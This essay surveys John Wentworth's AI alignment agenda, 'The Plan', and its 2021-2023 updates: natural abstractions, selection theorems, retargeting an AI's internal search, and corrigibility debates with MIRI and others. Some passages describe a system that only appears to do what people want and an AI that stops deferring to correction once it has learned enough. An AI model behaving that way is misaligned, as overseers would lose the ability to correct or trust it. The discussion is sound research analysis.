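# John Wentworth's plan for AI alignment and its yearly updates

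## The 2021 plan and the ideas about agents behind it

The Plan is a research agenda for AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want it to. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who works mostly on the mathematics of abstraction, published it on the forum LessWrong in December 2021 and has posted an update at the end of every year since. Wentworth started with the question of what it means for anything to have a goal, whereas much alignment research starts from the AI systems that companies are building now.

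Wentworth's idea was to understand agents and abstractions well enough to read goals and concepts out of a real system, and then to build an AI that learns human values and acts on them. In this literature, an agent is a system that acts as if it has goals and a model of its world. A person is an agent, and a bacterium, a market or an AI may be one too. An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps only the information that matters far away or later. For example, "tree" is an abstraction of a very large number of molecules. Interpretability research examines the inside of a neural network to find out what it represents and computes.

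### Bacteria, markets and committees

He came to the question through biology and finance. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he described how the bacterium *E. coli* finds sugar. At that scale any single reading of the sugar concentration is very noisy, so the cell tracks the trend. Molecules on its surface gain phosphate groups as the sugar increases and drift back to a baseline when the level holds steady. The cell keeps swimming if the trend is upward, and otherwise stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe the cell as gathering information, modelling its surroundings and making decisions, but their equations contain only chemical quantities that raise and lower one another. Wentworth knew of no way to recover the goal or the model from the equations, and a trained neural network poses the same difficulty.

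Wentworth found a sharper puzzle in financial markets. Coherence theorems show, roughly, that a system that never throws away resources behaves as if it were maximizing a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a single number. Markets are among the hardest systems to extract free money from, which raises the question of what a market's utility function is.

In general, a market has no single utility function. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and some time later 150 of each. The rate at which they will now trade Apple for Google depends on how they got there, because that affects how the wealth is divided between traders who prefer Apple and traders who prefer Google. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent, though one reader who searched the economics literature found no proof general enough to cover Wentworth's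 version.

Wentworth's answer, in *Why Subagents?* (2019), was to replace the single utility function with a committee. For example, a committee might have two options and two members, either of whom can veto a change. Option A is worth 2 to the first member and 1 to the second, while option B is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. The first member vetoes any move from A to B, and the second vetoes any move from B to A. The committee therefore keeps whichever option it has, so nobody can charge it for a series of trades that ends where it started.

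A single utility function could describe the committee's preferences between A and B by giving both the same utility, but it can't once there is a third option, C, worth (3, 1.5). Both members prefer C to A, so C needs a higher utility than A. But the committee won't trade B for A or C, or either of them for B, so all three would need the same utility. Any preferences over a finite number of options fit some committee of this kind, as long as they never run in a circle. The smallest number of members needed is called the order dimension of the preferences. Wentworth thought people might be built this way too. If an AI could calculate someone's values from a full map of the brain's connections, he would bet that it would find several optimizers negotiating with one another rather than just one.

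He later took back part of this. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the theory of agents, persuaded him that the committee was missing gains available to both members. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) gives the argument. Before any offers come in, the first member promises to let a move from A to B through with some probability, and the second promises to let a move from B to C through with some other probability. They choose the two probabilities so that the committee ends up with B exactly as often as before. The only change is that it sometimes has C where it would have had A, which both members prefer. A committee that can sign such contracts keeps signing them until it behaves like a single utility maximizer. The argument depends on the members being able to bind themselves and expecting the same offers, so the committee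 model best describes systems whose parts cannot make binding deals.

### Goals as models of the world

One number or several, it is still unclear what a utility function is supposed to be, physically. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021) Wentworth translated it into the language of information theory. The starting point there is that an efficient code gives short descriptions to common outcomes, as Morse code gives the letter e a single dot. Under the best code for a given model, an outcome X with probability P(X) takes −log₂ P(X) bits. Now build a model out of the agent's utility function u by giving each outcome a probability proportional to 2 to the power u(X):

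P(X) = 2^u(X) / Z, where Z is the sum of 2^u over all outcomes

bits needed for X = −log₂ P(X) = log₂ Z − u(X)

expected bits = log₂ Z − expected u

Z does not depend on what the agent does, so the action that maximizes expected utility also minimizes the expected description length.

Say a finished house has utility 3 and a pile of lumber has utility 0. The model gives the house probability 8/9 and the lumber 1/9, so they take 0.17 bits and 3.17 bits to describe. Describing the outcome takes 1.67 bits on average if the builder's plan succeeds half the time, and 0.47 bits if it succeeds nine times in ten. Running the formula backwards turns any model into a utility function.

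The expected number of bits is the sum of the world's unpredictability (its entropy) and the distance between the world and the model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). If an agent cannot change the entropy, its only task is to make the world match the model. Its goal can then be interpreted as a description of how the world should look, which seems more promising to search for inside a physical system than a ranking of outcomes.

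Commenters on the post raised two difficulties. One was that the sum Z may be infinite if utility can grow without limit. Wentworth replied that one can leave the probabilities unnormalized and compare outcomes only with one another. Another commenter objected to the title. If a world takes 100 bits to describe and an agent dislikes a random quarter of its possible states, picking out one of the states it likes still takes 99.58 bits, so "optimizing" has compressed almost nothing. This objection is right about compression in the everyday sense, but it doesn't undermine the derivation, which counts bits only in the code built from the agent's own utility.

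### What human values refer to

None of this specifies what the outcomes are, a question Wentworth took up in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). Suppose someone looks after an old oak and wants it to be healthy. She infers its health from its leaves and bark, so its health is a latent variable, a quantity in her model of the world that she does not observe directly. An AI that aimed to raise her estimate of the oak's health could do so by painting its leaves green, but she wants the oak itself to be healthy.

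So the AI should aim at the real thing, but it first has to work out what that is. "The health of the oak" is a variable in her model. If the AI adopts her model, it takes on her mistakes and predicts the world badly. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may contain nothing that corresponds to her variable. Wentworth's extreme case is a person who wants ghosts to actually be happy, in a world without ghosts.

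People's choices don't fully reveal what they value. Someone may care about the happiness of strangers whose lives she can never affect, and none of her choices will show it. Asking people can also mislead an AI. Suppose it shows her pictures of possible worlds to rank, and a genocide is happening in some of them. She marks down the worlds where the pictures show mass graves but misses the others, so the AI learns that she objects to genocide only when it is visible. At the time, Wentworth thought this problem was the main conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates people, which has other problems.

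Trees, unlike ghosts, are a good case. A few months earlier, in *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth had given a reason to expect good cases to be common. The idea, now known as the natural abstraction hypothesis, is that many different minds formed in the same environment come to use nearly the same concepts.

He starts his argument by asking why many neural networks represent a concept such as "tree" in a way that is easy to find. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all there is to know about its trees, but nothing in it is labelled "tree", and finding the trees would be real work. Yet in many networks trained only to predict, the concept corresponds to the activity of one neuron, or to one direction in the activity of a few. Researchers had seen this in networks of quite different designs.

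Wentworth proposed that most of the detail in a tree makes no difference to anything at a distance. The exact position of a molecule in the bark affects the air outside, but within a short distance that effect is swamped by other things nobody has measured. Only a small amount of information survives, such as the kind of tree and its rough size and shape. A mind with limited capacity that wants to predict distant things has to keep that summary and can drop the rest. Since physics determines what survives, a person, an alien and a neural network should all arrive at about the same summary.

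Wentworth thought the concept of a human was natural in this way, and that people have values much as trees have branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up representing human values internally in a simple way. His evidence was about things like trees, and he extended it to values by analogy. He said much of his doubt was about how to treat the properties of an abstract object, as opposed to the object itself.

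If it did hold, alignment might come about almost by accident. Developers would take a network that already contained a concept of human values and train it further on rough data about what people want. Using that existing concept might be the easiest way for the network to score well. The data would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy for the network to learn the quirks of how people had collected it, and Wentworth warned that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. He put the chance of that second stage working at 10 to 20%, and of the whole route working at around 10%. The worst danger he saw was a system that only appeared to do what people wanted. A surer way would be to find the concept inside the network and use it directly, an idea he developed in 2022 as retargeting the search.

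### What selection produces

Whether a mind has such a tidy structure depends on how it came about. *Selection Theorems* (2021) proposed a research programme on that question. A selection theorem describes the internal structure that a selection process, such as evolution, training or competition for profit, tends to produce. The coherence theorems are an early example, since selection should weed out systems that waste resources. The committee argument is another. Wentworth wanted many more such theorems, to establish what kind of object a goal or a world model is, what its inputs and outputs are, and how cells or circuits implement it.

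His main lead was that search processes are more likely to find some good solutions than others. The possible settings of a network's parameters can be pictured as a landscape, with each good solution at the bottom of a basin. A process that starts at a random point and works downhill is more likely to end in a wide basin than a narrow one, because the wide one takes up more of the landscape. In evolution, mutation adds to this effect by pushing the descendants of a finely balanced design out of their basin. The surviving solutions also tend to be robust to small changes in the environment.

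This might explain why organisms and trained networks are so often modular, meaning that their parts interact heavily within themselves and only a little with each other. If a part has ten adjustable parameters but passes only a single number to the rest of the system, then near any working setting the parameters can shift in nine independent directions without changing that number. If the rest of the system depended on all ten separately, there would be no such directions. Keeping the parameters inside a module therefore widens the basin, so a search that favours wide basins should favour modules.

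The argument is informal and has critics. Replying to *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* (2021), Charlie Steiner suggested that it may run backwards for the evolution of body plans. A segmented body is useful, he argued, because a small mutation can make a large change, such as adding a whole segment, and that change is not automatically bad. Wentworth told AXRP that the field did not yet have the right language. Researchers were measuring modularity by how densely the nodes of a network connect, and he wanted a measure of how information flows between the parts. There was also no proof of the theorem he most needed, that a system which reliably steers distant parts of the world must contain a world model and a search process. Thomas Kwa later offered $5,000 to anyone who proved it before he did.

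### The plan of December 2021

*The Plan* (2021) gathers these threads into two steps. The first is to sort out the basic confusions about agency. The second is ambitious value learning, which means building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimizes for them. (Step three is an ellipsis and step four is "profit!".)

Wentworth used "confusion" to mean that nobody knew which questions mattered, which approximations were safe or how to divide the problem into parts. People who launch satellites know these things and expect to still know them for the next mission. He listed questions about alignment that should have had answers but didn't. One was whether *E. coli* is an agent and, if so, what it wants. Another was what program could work out a person's values in a form a machine could use, given an atom-by-atom scan of that person and unlimited computing power.

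Abstraction comes first because many of these questions depend on it. To say that a network contains no hidden agent, one needs a principled way to separate one part of a system from the rest. To aim an AI at something people care about, one has to connect their concept of it with the AI's. At the time, Wentworth was working toward a "thermometer of abstraction", a device that would measure which abstractions are present in a system and report them in a standard form. Thermodynamics became an experimental science once people could measure temperature, and he hoped a similar instrument could show whether a network has a concept of a tree or of human values. He had the beginnings of the mathematics in a result called the Telephone Theorem, and hoped to have algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. He planned to study why selected systems are modular next.

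Wentworth argued that building, testing and improving systems would not be enough, because iteration needs a good measure of success. A company that keeps adjusting its website to improve the wrong statistic will not become profitable, and no amount of work on the range of gliders will get one to the moon. Similarly, builders got from medieval castles to skyscrapers through metallurgy and structural engineering, not by raising ever taller stone towers. He still valued experiments, noting that failed attempts to build amplifiers led to the first decent understanding of semiconductors. He expected most of the labour to go into the theory-practice gap, the distance between a theory that holds on paper and a method that works on real systems. But he wanted experiments to test the theory, as loading a single beam does in structural engineering. The analogies clarify his position but don't show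 that alignment is as far off as the moon is for a glider. That conclusion depends on his claim that every available measure of alignment was a poor proxy for the real thing.

He chose ambitious value learning because it is the best outcome available. He thought every easier strategy probably had a fatal flaw except a simulated long reflection, in which AI imitates people working on alignment for a very long time and outputs what they come up with. He was glad to see others pursue it, but he had doubts, mainly about timing. He expected the catastrophe to happen before machine learning could imitate people accurately enough. The imitation would also work better if the researchers being copied were already far along, which is a reason to do the research first.

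He was much more critical of a variant called HCH, in which a person answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. He called it an infinite bureaucracy that would fail as real ones do. One commenter replied that HCH was meant only to let people keep up with the judgement of the systems they train, not to simulate a long reflection. Wentworth thought keeping up would be even harder. Another commenter doubted the comparison with bureaucracies because the person at the top of HCH can weigh all the reports and overrule them. Wentworth said that, in his experience, real bureaucracies fail even though they also pass a lot of information upward.

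### The forecasts, and the argument with MIRI

In the post, Wentworth gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time. His median estimate for the arrival of AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at about the human level, was 10 to 15 years away, though he called this a gut estimate. He expected that within about five years the field would go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a shared set of questions and tools. At the least, he expected to have a workable paradigm of his own by then, even if nobody else joined him.

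Wentworth would change course only if AGI came within 18 to 24 months. He allowed that long to put something together from whatever people understood by then, though he expected it to take under a year. One commenter pointed out that somebody would also have to persuade the AGI's builders to use the result, and then to fit it into their system. The better-than-even figure is the boldest of his estimates, and the post gives no calculation for it. In the comments, he added that a large part of that probability came from other people's work, especially MIRI's.

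MIRI's record was also the obvious reason to doubt Wentworth, since its researchers had worked on the foundations of agency for years and progress had been slow. He thought they had been asking slightly the wrong questions. They wanted to design an AI with particular guarantees, such as values that stay stable when it rewrites itself, and understanding agents in general came second. His example was the study of "tiling" agents, which make copies of themselves. He saw tiling as a basic model of evolution that could be checked against real organisms. MIRI had framed it as a problem about proof systems that prove things about their successors, which is not where someone trying to understand a bacterium would start. He expected the general theory to be easier to find than the special one, because biology, economics and machine learning are full of data about it. He still called MIRI the best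 organization at this kind of work.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, disagreed in the comments, arguing that MIRI had been trying to understand agency in general all along. He said its researchers used proof systems because those were the only models they could say anything about, and that someone interested in only one kind of agent would have rejected them as too unrealistic. *Embedded Agency*, the MIRI document closest to Wentworth's programme, had not mentioned AI at all before editing. Garrabrant concluded that MIRI's slow progress should count against Wentworth's forecast at least as much as if MIRI had pursued exactly Wentworth's project for half as long. He did not think this was a large correction, because MIRI had averaged only about four visible researchers on these questions over the decade and he expected the questions to get far more attention in the next one.

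Wentworth accepted that a general theory had been in the background throughout, but said MIRI had seldom tried to produce one directly. Their remaining difference was over self-reference, the way an agent reasons about itself, which had been central to MIRI's work. Wentworth expected self-reference to become much easier once the simpler foundations were in place, because one can understand the agency of *E. coli* without understanding a human's, but not the reverse. Garrabrant agreed with the point about *E. coli*, and each man endorsed the other's research. Wentworth wrote that his own path would have looked much more like MIRI's if he had thought self-reference was the bottleneck.

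## 2022: Finding an AI's search process and giving it a new goal

In 2020, Wentworth suggested that developers might find the concept of human values inside a network and use it directly. He turned this suggestion into a strategy in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He had noticed, with some help, that people proposing alignment schemes tended to describe something complicated, mention that great interpretability tools would make it work far better, and then return to the complicated part. He thought that anyone with such good tools could skip the complicated scheme.

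### Retargeting the search

The strategy depends on two assumptions. The first is that the AI has an internal concept of whatever its developers want to aim it at, which the natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to expect. This alignment target could be human values, the user's intentions, the imitation of people, or corrigibility, which is an AI's disposition to let people correct it, change it or shut it down. The second is that training has produced a general-purpose search process inside the AI, which takes a description of a problem and returns a plan, for a wide range of problems.

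If both hold, the developers find the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to use the concept as its goal. Suppose training has left a customer-service AI with an internal planner that works toward high satisfaction ratings. The AI probably also has a concept of what each customer wanted, because that helps it predict the ratings. The developers would change the planner's goal from high ratings to what the customer wanted.

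Wentworth expected the real procedure to be messier. The developers would probably have to build the target from several of the AI's concepts. They would also have to keep retargeting the search during training, while it was only partly formed, so that an AI with the wrong goal never got the chance to act. They would need experiments to learn which targets the AI's concepts could express. He guessed that user intention or human imitation would be easier to express than human values.

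Researchers often divide alignment into an outer problem, choosing a good goal for an AI to pursue, and an inner problem, making sure the AI pursues that goal rather than another that happened to score well in training. Retargeting removes the inner problem because the developers set the goal by hand. Wentworth thought most rival schemes only moved the hard part from one black box to another.

The method leaves the outer problem unsolved, and Wentworth did not think it was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target would be fatal. Ideally, the target would fail gracefully. The AI would also have to be competent enough to keep the same target when its own concepts changed.

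Either assumption could be false. Wentworth answered that this would probably damage the rival schemes too. He also raised the possibility that an AI without a retargetable search wouldn't be very dangerous. If such an AI can be dangerous, the method doesn't apply to some of the systems it is most needed for.

### Why training might produce a planner

Many readers took "search" to mean guessing whole plans and throwing out the bad ones, which is far too slow for hard problems. Wentworth replied later that month with *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), pointing out that people can plan for goals they have never had before. In one job, an acquaintance of his found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, set a website's moderation policies and got books shipped abroad by Christmas. The acquaintance did most of these tasks decently despite doing them only once.

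Wentworth's example is planning a trip to the grocery store. Suppose there are a dozen stores around town and 40 half-hour slots in the week. The shopper starts with her calendar, because it is the tightest constraint, rather than comparing all 480 combinations. She leaves the location for later because there is a store near almost everywhere. Her calendar has two free slots, on Tuesday morning and Thursday evening. Frozen food has to go straight home, and on Tuesday she has to go on to work, so she chooses Thursday and then picks the store nearest her office.

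The shopper began by ignoring every constraint except time. Computer scientists call this relaxing the problem, and it is a general way to generate heuristics, the rules of thumb that guide a search. In a maze, for instance, if you ignore the walls, the shortest path is a straight line, and its length gives a rough idea of which passages to try first. A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses such estimates.

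These rules of thumb depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Checking the calendar first also helps when planning a dentist's appointment or a trip to the movies, but it would hardly help someone with endless free time. Wentworth explains this by arguing that an environment imposes the same constraints on nearly everything one does in it, and that the same few tend to limit the options most. A planner can therefore learn its rules of thumb once and use them for many goals.

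To predict what training would produce, he used the idea that training favours compact solutions because they leave more parameters free to vary. An AI that faces varied problems can store many special tricks or a few general ones, and the general ones take less room. Planning also breaks problems into smaller problems of the same kind. To plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle, one can first work out how to get to Sacramento, using the same procedure with a different destination. A planner with Seattle built in as its destination could not do that. So training should favour planners that take their goal as an input, which developers could change.

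Thane Ruthenis added that agents often face new problems, and that an agent can't rely on memorized answers to survive them if failure is fatal. Wentworth agreed that he had missed this.

Ivan Vendrov, who had previously argued that training does not select for inner search, said the post had shifted his view substantially. But he thought the argument from subproblems applied only to recurrent networks, which can run the same machinery repeatedly, and not to transformers, the design behind today's language models. (Transformers do loop in one respect, since they read back what they have already written.) He also rejected the argument from compactness. He said that if most of a network's parameters were free to vary, it should be possible to shrink GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq replied that having half the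 directions free would already give a very wide basin, and that the free directions need not line up with individual parameters, so one could not simply delete spare parameters. His reply addresses Vendrov's figure but doesn't establish how strongly training favours a planner.

Training may also be unable to reach such a solution. One commenter on Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* pointed out that real training takes small local steps. Finding a solution with 1,000 parts takes time exponential in 1,000 if it is useless until every part is in place, but only exponential in 50 if training can assemble it from useful chunks of at most 50 parts. The comment was about learning in general, but it implies that a compact planner will emerge only if a partly built one is already useful.

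Oliver Sourbut noted that the definition of search seems to cover matrix inversion, which solves a broad class of curve-fitting problems but is not what he would call search. Leon Lang asked where the solutions to the subproblems come from, if not from guessing. Wentworth replied that guessing is fine for small problems, and that the main work is reducing a big problem to small ones. *Searching for Search*, published that November, argued that it is unclear what "search" is and that researchers have very little idea which algorithms networks learn. This is a difficulty for a strategy that requires someone to find a search process inside a network.

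### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, called retargeting an interesting baseline but preferred the complicated schemes, partly because they still benefit from poor interpretability tools. In debate, for example, two AIs argue against each other and a person judges. Even if the tools could show only whether particular neurons are active, one debater could use them to point out that its opponent is thinking about how to make pathogens. Retargeting can't use that kind of clue, because it requires knowing where the goal is and how to rewrite it. Wentworth agreed that this was a crux. His earlier answer, that the rival schemes also fail if interpretability fails, doesn't cover Shah's case, in which the tools work a little.

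Shah also doubted that the AIs that matter would contain a retargetable search. He saw this as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. Search also takes a lot of computation, and a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the work is in coming up with those plans. In the customer-service example, if every plan the AI considers is a way of getting good ratings, telling it to pick the one that helps the customer most may not achieve much.

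Wentworth suspected that Shah was thinking of brute-force search. Shah said he wasn't, and argued that even with A*, changing the goal would mean changing the heuristics too, and that good heuristics are very specific to the goal. Wentworth replied that relaxation generates heuristics automatically and that many heuristics don't depend on the goal.

Shah then posed a dilemma. The search might be a subroutine that another part of the AI calls after deciding what to work on. In that case the other part is the one that needs aligning, and it is unclear how retargeting the subroutine would help. Or the whole AI might be one search with one permanent goal. But then training would strongly favor shortcuts that work only for that goal, so the search won't be general.

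Wentworth chose the subroutine, but proposed that developers replace only the goal of its outermost call. He expected the search to produce most of its own subgoals by calling itself on smaller problems. In the shopper example, this would mean replacing "get groceries" with another errand. She would still look for a free slot, because the new errand needs one too.

Shah accepted this as a plausible design and saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He said he had not been thinking about the recursion. He still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to their training tasks, with search playing a minor role. Neither man pointed to a trained network in which anyone had found such a process.

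### Whether there is one goal to replace

Shah had also asked whether one could retarget an adult human, given a full understanding of the brain and the power to edit it. He expected that this wouldn't work. Wentworth expected that it would, but that the resulting person would pursue the target single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal person. He conceded that most people seldom use their general search and mostly act out of habit.

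In the comments on the 2025 update, one reader argued that retargeting a mind to human values makes little sense, because values are spread throughout a mind. They are in its habits, drives and principles, its understanding of what things are for, and its ways of settling conflicts among all of these. Changing them to something precise might be about as hard as writing a new mind. The reader granted that, after perhaps a century of research, one could edit a person to work on a given maths problem for ten minutes, but argued that this would not mean the person has a slot holding an ultimate goal.

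Another commenter defended retargeting, arguing that a person who asks what she would do if she had completely different goals comes up with plans not much worse than her usual ones. Her ability to plan must then be largely separate from her goals, at least for short periods. An edit that started such a hypothetical and never let it end would already direct a great deal of planning ability toward the new goals.

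The critic replied by imagining a clever person alone on an island for 50 years with plenty of supplies, and asked whether a simple edit could make this person spend much of that time on one hard problem in number theory. The critic argued that the person would eventually ask "why am I working on this?", and that removing the ability to ask would do too much damage, because solving a hard problem takes the same open-ended questioning about what is worth looking into.

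The critic considered several ways around this. One was to implant a memory of overseers who will reward a solution, but if such a memory is convincing, one could probably set up the real reward and skip the surgery. Another was to make the person fascinated by the problem, which might work for a mathematician who is already close to it but is hard to do for an unfamiliar problem. A third was to build a religion around the problem, which would have both drawbacks. After a few hours, the critic had become somewhat more optimistic, at least about well-defined research problems and about making many edits over time.

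I think the critic has the better of this exchange.

An AI has to solve subproblems, which explains why its smaller goals should be easy to swap, but its overall goal isn't necessarily stored in the same place. But the evidence on both sides comes from humans, and an AI may be built more simply.

### The 2022 update

In December 2022 Wentworth reported that the plan was going pretty well. He said he had privately estimated 8 years the year before, with about 3 for the core concepts and 5 for crossing the theory-practice gap. The better-than-even odds he had published allowed for bad surprises. He now thought that about 7 years remained and that progress might be slightly ahead of schedule.

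Wentworth still did not have the algorithms for finding abstractions in simulated environments, which he had hoped to have by the middle of the year. He and a colleague had each tried to calculate the natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, and it basically didn't work. A more local version of the calculation worked well on a network that generates images. Wentworth attributed part of the delay to conferences and training new researchers. He noted that theory moving faster than practice can be a sign that the theory is losing touch with reality, but he thought the gap was still too small to worry about much. The gap deserves more weight than he gave it, because the algorithms were among the few things in the 2021 plan with a target date.

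Wentworth had also changed his mind about the alignment target. In 2021 he had wanted to aim directly for ambitious value learning, and had mostly ignored corrigibility. Lists of what a corrigible AI should do seemed to him like a collection of unrelated tricks, and MIRI's attempts to formalize the idea had conflicted with expected utility maximization. He also thought an AI with the right values would be fairly corrigible anyway, since people want to be able to correct their AI.

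Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, reversed that last argument in conversation. As Wentworth understood him, if human values include corrigibility, then anyone who wants to express human values mathematically also has to solve the mathematical problems of corrigibility.

Wentworth went back to MIRI's results and found them less discouraging than he remembered. The only real barrier he saw was that an AI that defers to people because it is unsure what they want may stop deferring once it has learned all it can. He thought this mostly showed that researchers had assumed the wrong kind of structure for the AI. He also found an old suggestion of Yudkowsky's that corrigibility might have a simple core. An AI, or an alien, that was building an AI and knew it might make mistakes would want the new AI to accept correction.

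One reader thought this was circular, because if corrigibility is not a natural concept, AIs will use something else when they build other AIs, and there will be no examples from which to learn it. Wentworth was claiming only that corrigibility might be a coherent concept, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it does weaken the evidence for his claim. Another reader preferred "do what I mean" as a target. The reader argued that any advanced mind constantly has to expand short descriptions into detailed ones, so it should already have the machinery for interpreting an instruction as its author intended. Wentworth largely agreed, but wondered how safe a target it would be.

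Wentworth came to treat the choice of alignment target as an empirical question. He thought researchers should find out which targets an AI's internal language can express, and choose from those. His long-term aim was still ambitious value learning.

Wentworth thought the year's most important development was probably that researchers were converging on the same problems. He gave a 40% chance that within one to two years the field would settle on decoding the internal language of neural networks. He, Garrabrant and the alignment theorist Paul Christiano had all arrived at roughly the problem of abstraction by early 2022, and he thought interpretability researchers were approaching it from the experimental side. He wanted those researchers to work out mathematically what the English phrases they attached to parts of a network refer to. When a reader asked which of Garrabrant's work he meant,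 Wentworth said that Garrabrant had not published much on the topic and that the two had not caught up in a while, so outsiders had little way to check whether Garrabrant's work supported the claim of convergence.

In the comments he also updated his timelines. He thought AI was about one transformer-scale breakthrough away from human-level ability, and gave it a 20 to 30% chance of reaching that level in around five years. If a couple of years passed without such a breakthrough, he would expect human-level AI to take much longer.

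### What counts as a plan

In June 2022, Yudkowsky accused the field in *AGI ruin* of having no plan for surviving AGI. Wentworth had published "The Plan" six months earlier, but he used the word "plan" differently from most people, as he explained that October in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets*.

When nobody knows the steps to a goal, Wentworth advises imagining many possible routes and working on whatever blocks most of them, which he calls a robust bottleneck. The plan itself is only a guess about which route will work. For example, someone who wanted to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940 had no list of known steps to follow, unlike a high-school student who wants to be a doctor, and the existing theories didn't work. Working on robust bottlenecks would have meant getting quick at building prototypes, finding ways to see the electric fields inside a material, and tracking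 down the cause of every odd result. That work might have revealed the importance of very pure silicon, which turned out to be one of the keys.

By his account, this is why his research remained useful after he switched toward corrigibility. He had worked on abstraction because it was a bottleneck for many approaches, and it was a bottleneck for the new one too. An obvious weakness is that someone who treats a plan as a guess can excuse almost any change to it. Wentworth proposed an outside check, which is that people with different agendas should run into the same bottleneck over time if it is robust. He again gave Christiano and Garrabrant as examples.

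A reader of the 2022 update asked whether Wentworth still meant to build an aligned AGI unilaterally. He replied that people often make plans for a "we" that will never follow them. He thought a real plan relies only on what the planner can do and what other people can be expected to do anyway. For example, he could write a paper to tempt complex systems researchers to develop the theory further. He expected the big AI companies to drift with the prevailing ideas rather than become well-run organizations that cooperate to build a safe AGI. If the field settled on decoding networks, he thought there was a strong chance the companies would follow.

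## 2023: The mathematics of concepts that different minds share

By the end of 2023, Wentworth had rewritten the plan around interpretability. The first step in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) is to understand agency and abstraction well enough to read an AI's concepts reliably. The second is to find a good alignment target among those concepts and retarget the AI's search toward it. The plan now depended on reading the concepts correctly, and Wentworth thought interpretability researchers were using the wrong approach.

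### Choosing the units

To interpret a network, researchers have to decide which of its parts stand for something. They might pick single neurons, directions in the activity of many neurons, or simple components of the tables of weights that connect neurons. All of these units tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated things. Wentworth concluded that researchers had picked the wrong units, whereas many people conclude that networks are unavoidably messy. Researchers had chosen structures that were easy to measure, and he saw no reason why a network's concepts should follow those structures. His slogan was "We Don't Get To Choose The Ontology", where an ontology is the set of concepts that a mind or theory uses to divide up the world.

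He compares this to dividing up work in an office. Suppose a manager creates one team to pile up rocks and another to test widgets, and has them consult each other only about floor space. The widget team then pays someone to haul away all the rocks, which is within its budget and takes up no floor space. The problem determines where one can safely divide it, and finding those places takes work. In the same way, someone who models a network as a decision tree will need an absurdly large tree and may conclude that nobody could understand the network.

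Wentworth used to hold the messy view. In college he argued to a professor that nobody should expect to understand organisms, since they didn't evolve to be understandable. He changed his mind partly because of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits. Mutations can easily make almost any gene regulator control any other, yet the regulatory networks in real cells look nothing like random ones.

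He doesn't need the units to be perfectly clean. If an objective is everywhere within ε of what people want, the best outcome by that objective is within 2ε of the best possible one. The approximation causes trouble when it breaks down completely in some cases. Soviet planners who judged a nail factory by the number of nails got useless thumbtacks, and when they switched to weight they got big lumps of metal. Wentworth wants definitions that hold up under this kind of optimization, and his example is mutual information, which measures everything one signal reveals about another. If an engineer only makes sure that a device's radio leakage has zero correlation with its internal signals, a more sophisticated statistical test may still recover secrets, but no test can do so if the mutual information is zero.

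In these cases, people found sturdy concepts in fields that had looked hopeless. We don't yet know whether the same can be done for the inside of a neural network.

### The hoped-for grand theorem

Wentworth split the problem into two parts, working out which structures in an environment are natural abstractions and working out which structures in a trained system are its natural units of representation. He hoped to connect them with a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any system under selection pressure tend to correspond to natural abstractions in its environment.

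Researchers with such a theorem would know which parts of a network to examine and what those parts correspond to in the world. They could also build what Wentworth calls a pragmascope, a new version of the "thermometer of abstraction" in the 2021 plan. They would train a network on some environment, find the structures the theorem picks out, and translate them into a standard form that people can read.

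One of his experiments suggests why he wanted both halves. He had looked for a naive Bayes model, a simple kind of probabilistic model, in the equations that describe how *E. coli* finds sugar. The conditions for a match were linear, so he could solve them, but they left so much open that the solutions were extremely unstable. He took this to mean that the usual definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people rely on without noticing. One possible missing constraint is that the variables in an agent's model should correspond to real things around it.

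He now put his hopes for the half about trained systems in singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a network's possible parameter settings affects what it learns. One reader doubted that selection would determine the structures precisely enough. Fish fins and dolphin flippers do similar jobs, but a fin consists of parallel rays moved by muscles in the body, while a flipper has finger bones and muscles of its own. Selection may ensure that something does a job without determining which structure does it. The objection is serious for the grand theorem because a researcher who wants to edit a concept has to know where it is.

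### What survives in a gas

Wentworth made more progress on the environment, where his standard example is a gas in a box. Each collision between two molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. An observer who is even slightly unsure of the starting conditions soon loses all information about the motion except the quantities that collisions cannot change, which are the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. Wentworth's 2025 update explains that the best possible prediction is then a standard distribution of velocities, determined completely by those three numbers.

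This holds for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it is a fact about the gas. Nate Soares of MIRI made the same point about predicting the velocity of one particular molecule. Someone who knew the starting conditions precisely enough and could simulate everything since then could predict it. Anyone who falls far short of that, however intelligent, has to rely on the average energy.

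The Telephone Theorem extends the idea beyond gases. It concerns a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, like a message whispered down a line. The amount of information about the start can never rise along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. Far enough along, each link passes on nearly all the information it received. In the long run, information is either conserved perfectly or lost completely. Whatever survives must be a quantity that one can work out equally well from neighbouring links, like the energy of the gas.

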